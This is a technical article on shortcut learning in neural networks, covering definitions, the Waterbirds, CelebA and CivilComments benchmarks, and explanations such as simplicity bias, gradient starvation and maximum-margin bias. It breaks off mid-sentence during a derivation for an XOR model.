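# Shortcut learning under empirical risk minimisation and its signatures in training dynamics

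## What is shortcut learning?

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a model gets its training examples right by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defining shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess fairly well from the hospital alone because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others.

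In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that research communities study the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. One of those names, the "Clever Hans effect", refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Many papers write "spurious feature" where others write "shortcut feature". In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat the two as near-synonyms, though "spurious" tends to describe accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" tends to describe features that a model picks up easily.

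### Minimising the average

The standard way to train such models is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network computes. The risk is called "empirical" because it is the average loss over the training set, used in place of the unknown average loss over all the inputs the model will ever receive. Every example counts for $1/n$, and the formula has no term for why a prediction is correct.

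In a large network nobody can solve for the minimum directly, so training approaches it in small steps. It begins at the initialisation $\theta_0$, a set of starting weights that are either random or copied from a network with earlier training. Gradient descent then works out how the average loss $L$ changes with each weight, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

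where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After $T$ steps the drift from initialisation is $\theta_T - \theta_0$, which has a size and a direction. It differs from the weight norm $\lVert\theta_T\rVert$, the length of the weight vector measured from zero. Whatever the weights have picked up in training lies in the drift, shortcuts included, though mixed with everything else the network has learned.

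### Groups, counterexamples and a worked case

A core feature is a property of the input that defines the correct label, such as the bird in a bird classification task. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data without defining it, such as the scenery behind the bird. The two agree in most training examples, which are called the majority. The minority consists of counterexamples, which are examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

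Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) measure shortcut learning in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by dividing the data into one group for each combination of label and shortcut value. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. They report both the average accuracy and the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

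Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The bird appears against its usual background in 950 of them but not in the other 50, which show 25 birds of each kind. Two rules could classify these images. One looks only at the background. The other looks only at the bird and errs on 10% of the images for every combination of bird and background, because some birds are blurred or far away.

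| | Background-only rule | Bird-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 950 majority images | 0 | 95 |
| Errors on the 50 minority images | 50 | 5 |
| Average error | 5% | 10% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 90% |

If the loss counts errors and these are the only two rules available, ERM selects the background rule. That rule is wrong only on the minority images, so the bird-based rule would need an error rate below 5% to be selected instead. The 50 counterexamples are the only evidence in the training set against the background rule, and they make up 5% of the examples over which the loss is averaged.

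A real network can combine both cues, and if it is large enough it can also memorise the 50 minority images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on a dataset of this kind until it fitted every training image, including the minority. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. When the training loss is near zero, the ERM formula no longer distinguishes a rule that relies on the background from one that does not, so something else must explain why gradient descent arrives at one fitting rule rather than another. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a pure background rule scores in the toy case.

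### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Developers usually shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing, so in the test set, as in the training set, about 95% of birds appear on their usual background. On this test set the background-only rule scores about 95% and the bird-based rule about 90%, so the faulty rule ranks first. If the test set showed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, the background-only rule would drop to 50% and the bird-based rule would stay at 90%.

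Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by sorting decision rules into nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on fresh data from the same distribution (an "i.i.d." test, for independent and identically distributed). Shortcuts do both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set ("out-of-distribution" data), where the intended solution still works.

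They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An i.i.d. test cannot show which of these it learned. When they removed the link between location and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on location. Whether a feature can serve as a shortcut depends partly on the model. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used location in this task.

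Delzer and Bender also point out that validation data, the held-out examples developers use to choose between models and settings, normally has the same correlation as the training set and very few minority examples. If one set aside 200 of the 1,000 photographs above, about ten would be counterexamples, and a single image would change the measured minority accuracy by about ten percentage points. Checking accuracy by group therefore helps only if someone has labelled the groups and collected enough examples from the rare ones.

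### The benchmarks

The 97.3% and 60.0% figures come from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, with oceans and lakes for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which makes worst-group accuracy easier to measure but also makes model selection easier than it would be in practice. Sagawa and colleagues reweight the average accuracy to the training proportions, so it still describes performance on the skewed distribution. Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust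 Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives separate results for a version with corrected labels.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, usually labelled by hair colour, blond or dark. The shortcut is gender, because few of the men are blond. Blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The correlation was already in the photographs, whereas in Waterbirds it was created by pasting birds onto backgrounds. It is also harder to transfer the same hair cleanly to another person than to move a bird to another background.

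CivilComments is a text dataset with the same problem. The version in common use belongs to *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for data that shift between training and use. The task is to predict whether people rated a comment on an online article as toxic. A classifier may learn the shortcut of treating any mention of eight demographic identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White) as a sign of toxicity. Splitting each identity by toxic and non-toxic gives 16 evaluation groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which puts the dataset at 450,000 comments, found that ERM had the highest average accuracy of the methods it compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy.

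The last benchmark lets the experimenter vary how reliably the shortcut predicts the class. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, put a coloured border round each picture, one colour per class, and let the border match the class with probability $\rho$ during training. They test on images with borders as in training, on clean images without borders, and on grey images with only the border. Accuracy on the clean images was 78.2% at $\rho = 0.5$, 74.8% at 0.8, about 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1.0, where chance is 10%. At $\rho = 1.0$ the border always matches the class, so a network can classify every training image from the border alone.

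### Correlated, encoded, used

Researchers make three different claims about shortcut features, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a feature correlates with the label. This is a claim about the data, so anyone can check it by counting, before any model exists. The second is that a model encodes the feature in its internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a linear classifier that tries to predict the feature from those numbers while the model stays frozen. The third is that the model uses the feature to make predictions. Testing this requires an intervention, such as changing the background of an image while keeping the bird. Shortcut reliance is how much the predictions change as a result. In the worked case, this intervention would change the background-only rule's prediction on every image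 but would never affect the bird-based rule's predictions.

How much an encoded shortcut affects a model's predictions can depend on the classifier applied to the representation. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a handful of examples, reports that background noise mostly affects the length of a model's feature vectors, while the sound of interest mostly affects their direction. Classifiers that compare vectors by dot product, which depends on length, were more prone to exploit the background, while those that compare only the angle were more robust. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests separately how easily a classifier trained on a frozen representation can use a shortcut and what rule a network learns when all of it is trained.

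Inconsistent terminology also makes the distinction less clear. Most papers call a feature "spurious" if it correlates with the label for the wrong reasons, whether or not a model uses it. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, reserves the word for correlated features that the classifier treats as part of the class, and calls them harmful only when the feature alone can trigger the prediction in an image with no object of that class.

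Worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether a model uses a shortcut. A model may do badly on waterbirds over land because it follows the background, because 56 training examples are too few to learn from, or because some of those birds are hard to see or mislabelled. High accuracy in every group is therefore stronger evidence of low reliance on the shortcut than low accuracy in one group is of high reliance.

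### What makes a feature "non-defining"?

Calling a feature a shortcut assumes that someone can say which feature defines the label. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they think people usually have firm expectations about it. In one of their more awkward examples, an image network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals, so the network's mistake is treating it as the whole definition.

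Researchers have since tried to define shortcut learning formally. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed formal definition and describe three existing approaches, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails under a shift in the data, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes can overturn. These approaches can classify the same feature differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and night-time brightness, both of which depend on the moon. Night-time brightness does not cause tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. Night-time brightness therefore need not be a shortcut by the test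 of Geirhos and colleagues.

Li and colleagues define a shortcut relative to another feature and a particular model. For example, background is a shortcut relative to bird if the model tends to separate pairs of images that show the same kind of bird on different backgrounds and group together pairs that show different birds on the same background. A score from 0 to 1 measures how strong the shortcut is, and a model that classifies by background alone scores 1. The definition fits this example well, but it is broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. The model's own output, treated as a feature, can meet the condition regardless of what caused the mistakes.

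*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) defines spurious features using an imagined "ideal" dataset in which every label occurs equally often with every nuisance factor, so that cows also appear in deserts. The robust features $T$ are the smallest summary of the input that keeps all the information about the label in that dataset. A representation $T'$ contains spurious features if $T$ does not fully determine it, or $H_{\text{ideal}}(T' \mid T) > 0$, where $H$ measures the uncertainty about $T'$ that remains once $T$ is known. This definition is precise once someone has listed the nuisance factors, but choosing them takes judgement.

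*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. Read strictly, this excludes the cleanest cases, where the core feature fully determines the label. If a bird's species determines the label, the background adds no information about it, even in training. The definition works when the core feature, as the model receives it, leaves some uncertainty about the label.

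Using the shortcut may even be sensible where there is such doubt. Hermann and colleagues note that when the two features correlate, the best possible classifier may itself rely on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore count only reliance beyond the optimal classifier's as bias. This is a stricter definition than one that counts any reliance, and it is hard to apply outside synthetic data because the optimal classifier is seldom available for comparison.

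In practice, researchers seem to decide case by case which correlations count as shortcuts. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it could do harm. The correlation used by the pneumonia detector fails all four tests, which may be why the example is cited so often. In the CelebA dataset, whether blond hair counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Sagawa and colleagues train models to recognise blond hair and treat gender as the shortcut, while Truong and Truong train models to recognise smiling and treat blond hair as the shortcut.

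## Why does training favour shortcuts?

Networks learn shortcuts even in tasks where another feature already predicts the label perfectly, as the bird does in Waterbirds. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call these perception tasks and point out that the common explanation of shortcut learning, that the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, cannot apply to them. Shortcut learning in these tasks must therefore depend on which of the rules that fit the training data gradient descent reaches, or on how far it has got when training stops.

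### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary them separately, they built synthetic data from two hidden numbers per example, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number gives the right label with a chosen probability. They then multiplied each number by its own amplification factor and embedded both in a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction. A larger factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

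The core feature's predictivity was fixed at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was more amplified. If the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. With a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 and 64 times the core's amplification, networks were more biased towards the shortcut than the optimal classifier would be, and the bias grew with network depth. In an image version, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even when that colour was less predictive.

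In the test closest to real photographs, Hermann and colleagues altered Waterbirds images by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour. Accuracy rose on images where the bird and background did not match. Comparisons at the same background predictivity separate availability from usefulness, because the background predicts the label equally well and only how easily it can be read changes.

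They also give a theory for very wide two-layer networks. Availability has no effect in a linear network, but with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, the more available of two equally predictive features always has the advantage. The proof assumes tightly clustered data and uses a quadratic approximation for part of the network's mathematics. The advantage first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

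Availability is mostly a name for whatever makes a feature easy to use. The other accounts try to say what that is.

### Simplicity bias

One possible explanation is that shortcut features need simpler decision boundaries. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. If all positive examples lie above 0.1 on some coordinate and all negative ones lie below −0.1, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along that coordinate (a "5-slab"), the boundary needs four.

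In one experiment, networks were trained on inputs with 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, each sufficient on its own for perfect accuracy. When the linear coordinate was replaced with values drawn at random from other examples, the networks' ability to rank positives above negatives fell to chance. Scrambling all 49 complex coordinates instead had no effect, so the networks had ignored every feature except the simplest. Networks trained on images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck likewise used the digit and ignored the photograph.

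These features were all perfectly predictive, so relying on only the simplest did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues therefore made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, which limits any rule based on it alone to 95% accuracy. The slab coordinates still allowed 100% accuracy, but the networks relied exclusively on the linear one. They favoured the simpler feature over more predictive ones, which reduced their accuracy even without any shift in the data.

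The proofs of this claim cover less than the experiments do. Shah and colleagues prove it for networks with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and noise. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and prove the bias under it, again for one hidden layer. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity describes what a network learns early in training but does not explain why the network fails to pick up the better feature later.

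### When every cue is equally good

If two cues predict the label equally well, any preference between them must come from the model or the training method. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) describes an early test with two such cues, in which a network relied on the low-level cue rather than the high-level one. The high-level symbols also took by far the most passes through the data to learn on their own. The paper suggests that both cues offer equally deep minima of the loss and that training settles in the one it can reach in fewer steps. When the experimenters added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network began to use the high-level cue as well.

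*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) made the test systematic. Its method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists watch how people change their rule for sorting cards. In the training set, all cues vary together. Small objects might always belong to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3, with each class having its own size, shape and colour. A small blue triangle, which never occurs in training, then shows which cue the network uses. The network has used size if it answers class 1, shape if it answers class 2, and colour if it answers class 3. Scimeca and colleagues tested each network on all combinations of cues and scored it once for each cue, with that cue defining the correct answer. A network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and chance for the others.

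The experimenters trained three kinds of network (a fully connected one, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer), each from ten random starting points. On images of simple shapes, all three scored near 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance for everything else, while ResNet-20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the experimenters removed colour from the set of cues, scale replaced it. On photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, gender, then age. None of these cues accounted for the networks' full accuracy on the training combinations, so the networks were probably using another, unlabelled cue.

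Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the geometry of parameter space, the space in which every point is one complete setting of the network's weights. Colour-based solutions and orientation-based solutions occupy separate regions of it, and both kinds have zero training loss. The question is how much room each region takes up. They compared the regions in three ways:

- They plotted the loss around each solution, and it was flatter around the colour-based ones.
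- They pushed a solution away from its position by a known distance, retrained it, and recorded how far they could push before it ended up using a different cue. Colour-based solutions survived the longest pushes, while the others tended to turn into colour-based ones.
- They traced a curve of near-zero loss from a colour-based solution to an orientation-based one. Networks along the curve used colour until close to the orientation end.

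On this account, simple rules should occupy more of parameter space, because a network with randomly drawn weights computes a function $f$ with probability at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$ and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues used the size of the smallest ResNet-20 variant that could memorise each cue's labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet-20 used the cues.

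The measured regions match the networks' preferences less closely. Shape-based solutions withstood larger perturbations than scale-based ones, although the networks used scale more than shape. The measure of complexity also depends on training, because a cue that is hard to learn by gradient descent will appear to need a large network. The probability bound applies to random weights, whereas training moves the weights in a particular direction. The geometry correlates with the choice of cue, but no experiment here changed the size of a region to test whether the choice would also change.

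The order of the cues was similar across architectures, but the degree of reliance on them varied, a difference that later work supports. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted artificial shortcuts in images and tested classifiers with and without them. Convolutional networks at low learning rates were less prone to adopt the shortcut completely. Vision transformers, particularly those given no information about where each image patch came from, almost entirely ignored the real content.

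### Gradient starvation

Simplicity may decide which feature a network learns first. Gradient starvation is an account of why the others then stay unlearned. Write the label as $y = \pm 1$ and the network's output as $f(x)$. The product $m = y f(x)$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is also confident. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the strength with which an example pulls on the weights is proportional to

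$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude 0.5 at $m = 0$ and about 0.007 at $m = 5$. Once a network confidently classifies waterbirds on water from the water, those photographs barely change its weights. They also show the bird, but the network learns little about birds from them because their gradient is so small.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give this a formal definition. If $s_1$ is the strength of one feature in the data and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to another, the first feature starves the second when

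$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening feature 1 weakens the response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof assumes the lazy regime, in which a very wide network's internal features stay almost fixed and its output is close to a linear function of its weights. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" in this sense mixes predictivity with availability.

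The accompanying experiment used points in a plane, arranged as two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Neither longer training, weight decay nor a different optimiser helped.

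A penalty on large outputs, called spectral decoupling, did help. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\hat{y}$ is the vector of the network's outputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary on the same shifted data. It was evidently capable of learning that boundary, and had failed to do so without the penalty because it was free to grow ever more confident on one feature.

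Under gradient starvation, the majority examples contribute little gradient once the shortcut fits them. The shortcut gets the counterexamples wrong, so their loss stays high until the network fits them another way. It could do this by learning the core feature or by memorising the counterexamples one at a time.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Which of these needs smaller weights depends on how many counterexamples there are. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work this out for linear classifiers, measuring the size of the weights by the length of the weight vector. Among classifiers that ignore the shortcut, let $v(S)$ be the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Let $v(S_{\min})$ be the shortest that gives the counterexamples (the minority) this margin and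 only has to classify the majority correctly. The second condition is weaker, so $v(S_{\min})$ is never longer than $v(S)$. The geometric skew is the difference between their lengths.

If $\lVert v(S_{\min})\rVert / \lVert v(S)\rVert$ is close to 0, fitting the few counterexamples without the shortcut takes a much shorter weight vector than fitting every example without it. The maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, then uses the shortcut for the majority and the remaining features for the counterexamples. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's weight in this classifier must then be substantial. If the ratio is close to 1, the shortcut's weight must be small.

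Statistical skew, their other mechanism, arises because gradient descent is slow to remove the weight it first gives a shortcut. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, a core feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight that increases the margin on the majority reduces it on the counterexamples. But when gradient descent starts from zero weights, its first step moves the shortcut's weight $10 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 8$ times as far as the core's. Because the shortcut's input is also ten times as large, its initial effect on the output is 80 times the core's. A model trained for any realistic time still keeps some of the shortcut's weight.

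Copying majority examples changes one skew but not the other. If every majority example appears ten times instead of once, the weight vector must still satisfy the same constraints, so the geometric skew is unchanged, but the average gradient tilts further towards the shortcut.

### The maximum-margin account

Puli and colleagues use inputs of the form $x = [Bz,\; y,\; \delta]$. The first entry is the shortcut $z = \pm 1$, which usually equals the label, scaled up by $B$. The second is the core feature, which is the label itself and has size 1. The many remaining entries, $\delta$, are random noise that differs between examples and is unrelated to the label.

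When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier:

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i$$

So training converges to the linear rule with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data. We can compare two ways of fitting the data when $B = 10$, with $k = 5$ counterexamples and $d = 300$ noise dimensions.

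The core solution puts weight 1 on the core feature and nothing elsewhere. Every margin is 1, and the squared norm is 1.

The shortcut solution puts weight $1/B = 0.1$ on the shortcut. Multiplied by an input of size 10, this gives each majority example a margin of 1 and each counterexample a margin of −1. Weights on the noise must therefore raise the margin of each of the five counterexamples by 2. Each counterexample's noise vector has a squared length of about $d = 300$, so adding $2/d$ times that vector (with the sign of the label) to the weights raises its margin by about 2. This adds about $(2/d)^2 \times d = 4/d$ to the squared norm of the weights for each counterexample, or $4k/d$ for all of them.

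| | Core solution | Shortcut and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on a majority example | 1 | 1 |
| Margin on a counterexample | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Squared norm | 1 | $1/B^2 + 4k/d = 0.010 + 0.067 = 0.077$ |

Both solutions fit every example, but the shortcut solution has about one-thirteenth of the squared norm. The minimum-norm solution uses both features. If the shortcut supplies a share $s$ of the majority's margin and the core feature supplies the rest, the squared norm is $(1-s)^2 + 0.077\,s^2$, which is smallest at $s \approx 0.93$. On a new counterexample, the shortcut therefore far outweighs the core feature, and the memorised noise doesn't help because the new example has different noise.

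These figures are an idealisation that treats the noise vectors as orthogonal, so that memorising one example affects no other. Random vectors in 300 dimensions are only nearly orthogonal. The product of one with itself is about 300, and with another it is typically about 17 in either direction. Puli and colleagues allow for this with a term $\varepsilon$ in their bound on the shortcut solution's squared norm:

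$$\gamma^2 k\,(\sqrt{d} + \varepsilon)^2 + \frac{(1 + \gamma\,\varepsilon\sqrt{dk})^2}{B^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{2}{d - 4\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}}$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $4k/d + 1/B^2$ again. With overlaps, the weights that memorise the five counterexamples also shift every majority example up or down at random. The shortcut's weight must rise to offset the worst of these shifts. This pushes the counterexamples further to the wrong side, so the memorising weights must grow to compensate. For 1,000 training examples, a rough calculation gives the shortcut solution a value of about 0.25 instead of 0.077, which is about three times as large but still a quarter of the core solution's value.

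Puli and colleagues prove the general result for a small enough minority (fewer than a tenth of the examples), enough noise dimensions and a large enough $B$. The result does not require overparameterisation, since it can hold even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. But the constants in the proof are very loose. They make the theorem apply only when $d$ is several million times $k \log(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so it does not formally cover $d = 300$.

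The main experiment used $d = 300$ and $B = 10$, with 1,000 training examples, about 100 of which were counterexamples. The linear model fitted all the training data but was right less than 40% of the time on test data in which the shortcut disagreed with the label 90% of the time. A small neural network trained on similar data also did worse than chance.

The worked example does not seem to explain this run. With 100 counterexamples, $4k/d$ alone is 1.33, which exceeds the core solution's entire squared norm. The minimum-norm blend would therefore lean towards the core feature, as it does above about 74 counterexamples. Overlaps do not explain the discrepancy, because they further increase the norm needed to memorise the counterexamples. The model may still have been some way from the maximum-margin direction after 50,000 passes through the data. In that case, what Nagarajan and colleagues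 call statistical skew would explain much of the result.

The linear result also appears to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found that a feature's scale had almost no effect on linear models. The results differ because the data differ. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the core feature was right only 90% of the time and the inputs had no spare noise dimensions, so no linear model could fit every example and the loss had a single best solution. Making a feature ten times larger then only makes its weight ten times smaller. Scale matters in the task of Puli and colleagues because many solutions fit perfectly and training favours those with a smaller norm. The shortcut solution has the smaller norm in this task, although other work claims the opposite for deep networks.

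### Telling the accounts apart

The simplicity and margin accounts cannot replace each other. In the linear task, both features need a single straight cut, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, which therefore cannot explain why the shortcut wins. Their slab data are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the margin account, because the networks learned a straight boundary that passed close to the data points when one using all the features would have lain further away. This result is still compatible with the maximum-margin theorem, which is about the length of a linear model's weight vector. In a deep network, short weights need not put the boundary far from the data.

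Starvation is harder to separate from the margin account, since in both the problem comes from examples that the shortcut already classifies with confidence. The starvation theorem assumes that different examples are nearly orthogonal, and Puli and colleagues show that their linear task violates this assumption. Two majority examples with the same label share the shortcut, which alone contributes $B^2 = 100$ to their inner product, so the theorem does not cover this task. Spectral decoupling nevertheless brought the linear model to 100% test accuracy. Puli and colleagues attribute this to the penalty pushing all margins towards the same value. They prove that when there are more examples than dimensions, only the core feature can give every example an equal margin, because the shortcut always adds to some margins and subtracts from others. The informal starvation mechanism may still be at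 work in the linear task, because the majority's gradients shrink there too.

They criticise the geometric-skew result for a different reason. It shows only that the shortcut has some weight. In one of their examples, a linear model gave the shortcut positive weight but still classified every test counterexample correctly, because the core feature outweighed the shortcut.

Puli and colleagues compared ordinary training with four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling, on the standard benchmarks. With these losses, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9% on CivilComments. These are averages over two runs, and the two CelebA runs with ordinary training differed widely. The gains support the view that unrestrained confidence contributes to shortcut learning in real networks.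 They do not distinguish between the starvation and margin explanations, because a loss that limits confidence also prevents the majority's gradients from vanishing.

Ordinary training can come close to the same effect with the right settings. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both make training too unstable for margins to grow. But in the linear task, a very small penalty on the weights raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it, because a model that must keep its weights small gains more from the larger-scale feature. The learning-rate effect also conflicts with Suhail and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks resisted planted shortcuts better at low rates. The two studies used different data and measured reliance on shortcuts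 differently, and no experiment has yet varied the learning rate on both kinds of shortcut.

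## When is each feature learned?

In several of the accounts above, the network memorises the counterexamples to the shortcut and can then use the shortcut everywhere else. Memorising does not help in online training, where every step draws fresh examples, so the network can only bring its error to zero by learning the core feature. If it still follows the shortcut, it has not yet learned the core feature well enough, so the question becomes when it learns each feature.

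### A label that no single input reveals

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows both features through online training in a problem simple enough for proofs. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label with probability $1-\lambda$. The share of counterexamples, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and ½, and a small $\lambda$ means a strong shortcut. The remaining $d-3$ numbers are random noise.

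The correlations of the label with the single inputs are

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_3] = (1-\lambda) - \lambda = 1-2\lambda, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = -\mathbb{E}[x_1^2\,x_2] = -\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and the correlation with $x_2$ is zero for the same reason. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ carry no information about it until they are combined.

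The network has $p$ hidden neurons with ReLU units, and its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j^\top x).$$

Each vector of input weights $w_j$ starts in a random direction with a small length $\theta$, and each output weight $a_j$ starts at $+\theta$ or $-\theta$. Training adjusts both layers. LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's input weights into four parts and track the size of each:

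- The signal part lies along the direction that helps this neuron compute XOR. For a neuron with a positive output weight, this is $x_1 - x_2$, and for one with a negative output weight it is $x_1 + x_2$.
- The opposing part lies along the other of these two directions.
- The shortcut part is the weight on $x_3$.
- The orthogonal part is everything on the noise inputs.

Four neurons with nothing but signal parts are enough to compute XOR perfectly, one for each combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

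### Three phases

The first phase, Ia, is very short. The output starts near zero, so all examples pull on the weights about equally. A neuron is active on roughly half of the inputs, and the average of $y\,x_3$ is $1-2\lambda$, so one step changes the neuron's shortcut weight by about

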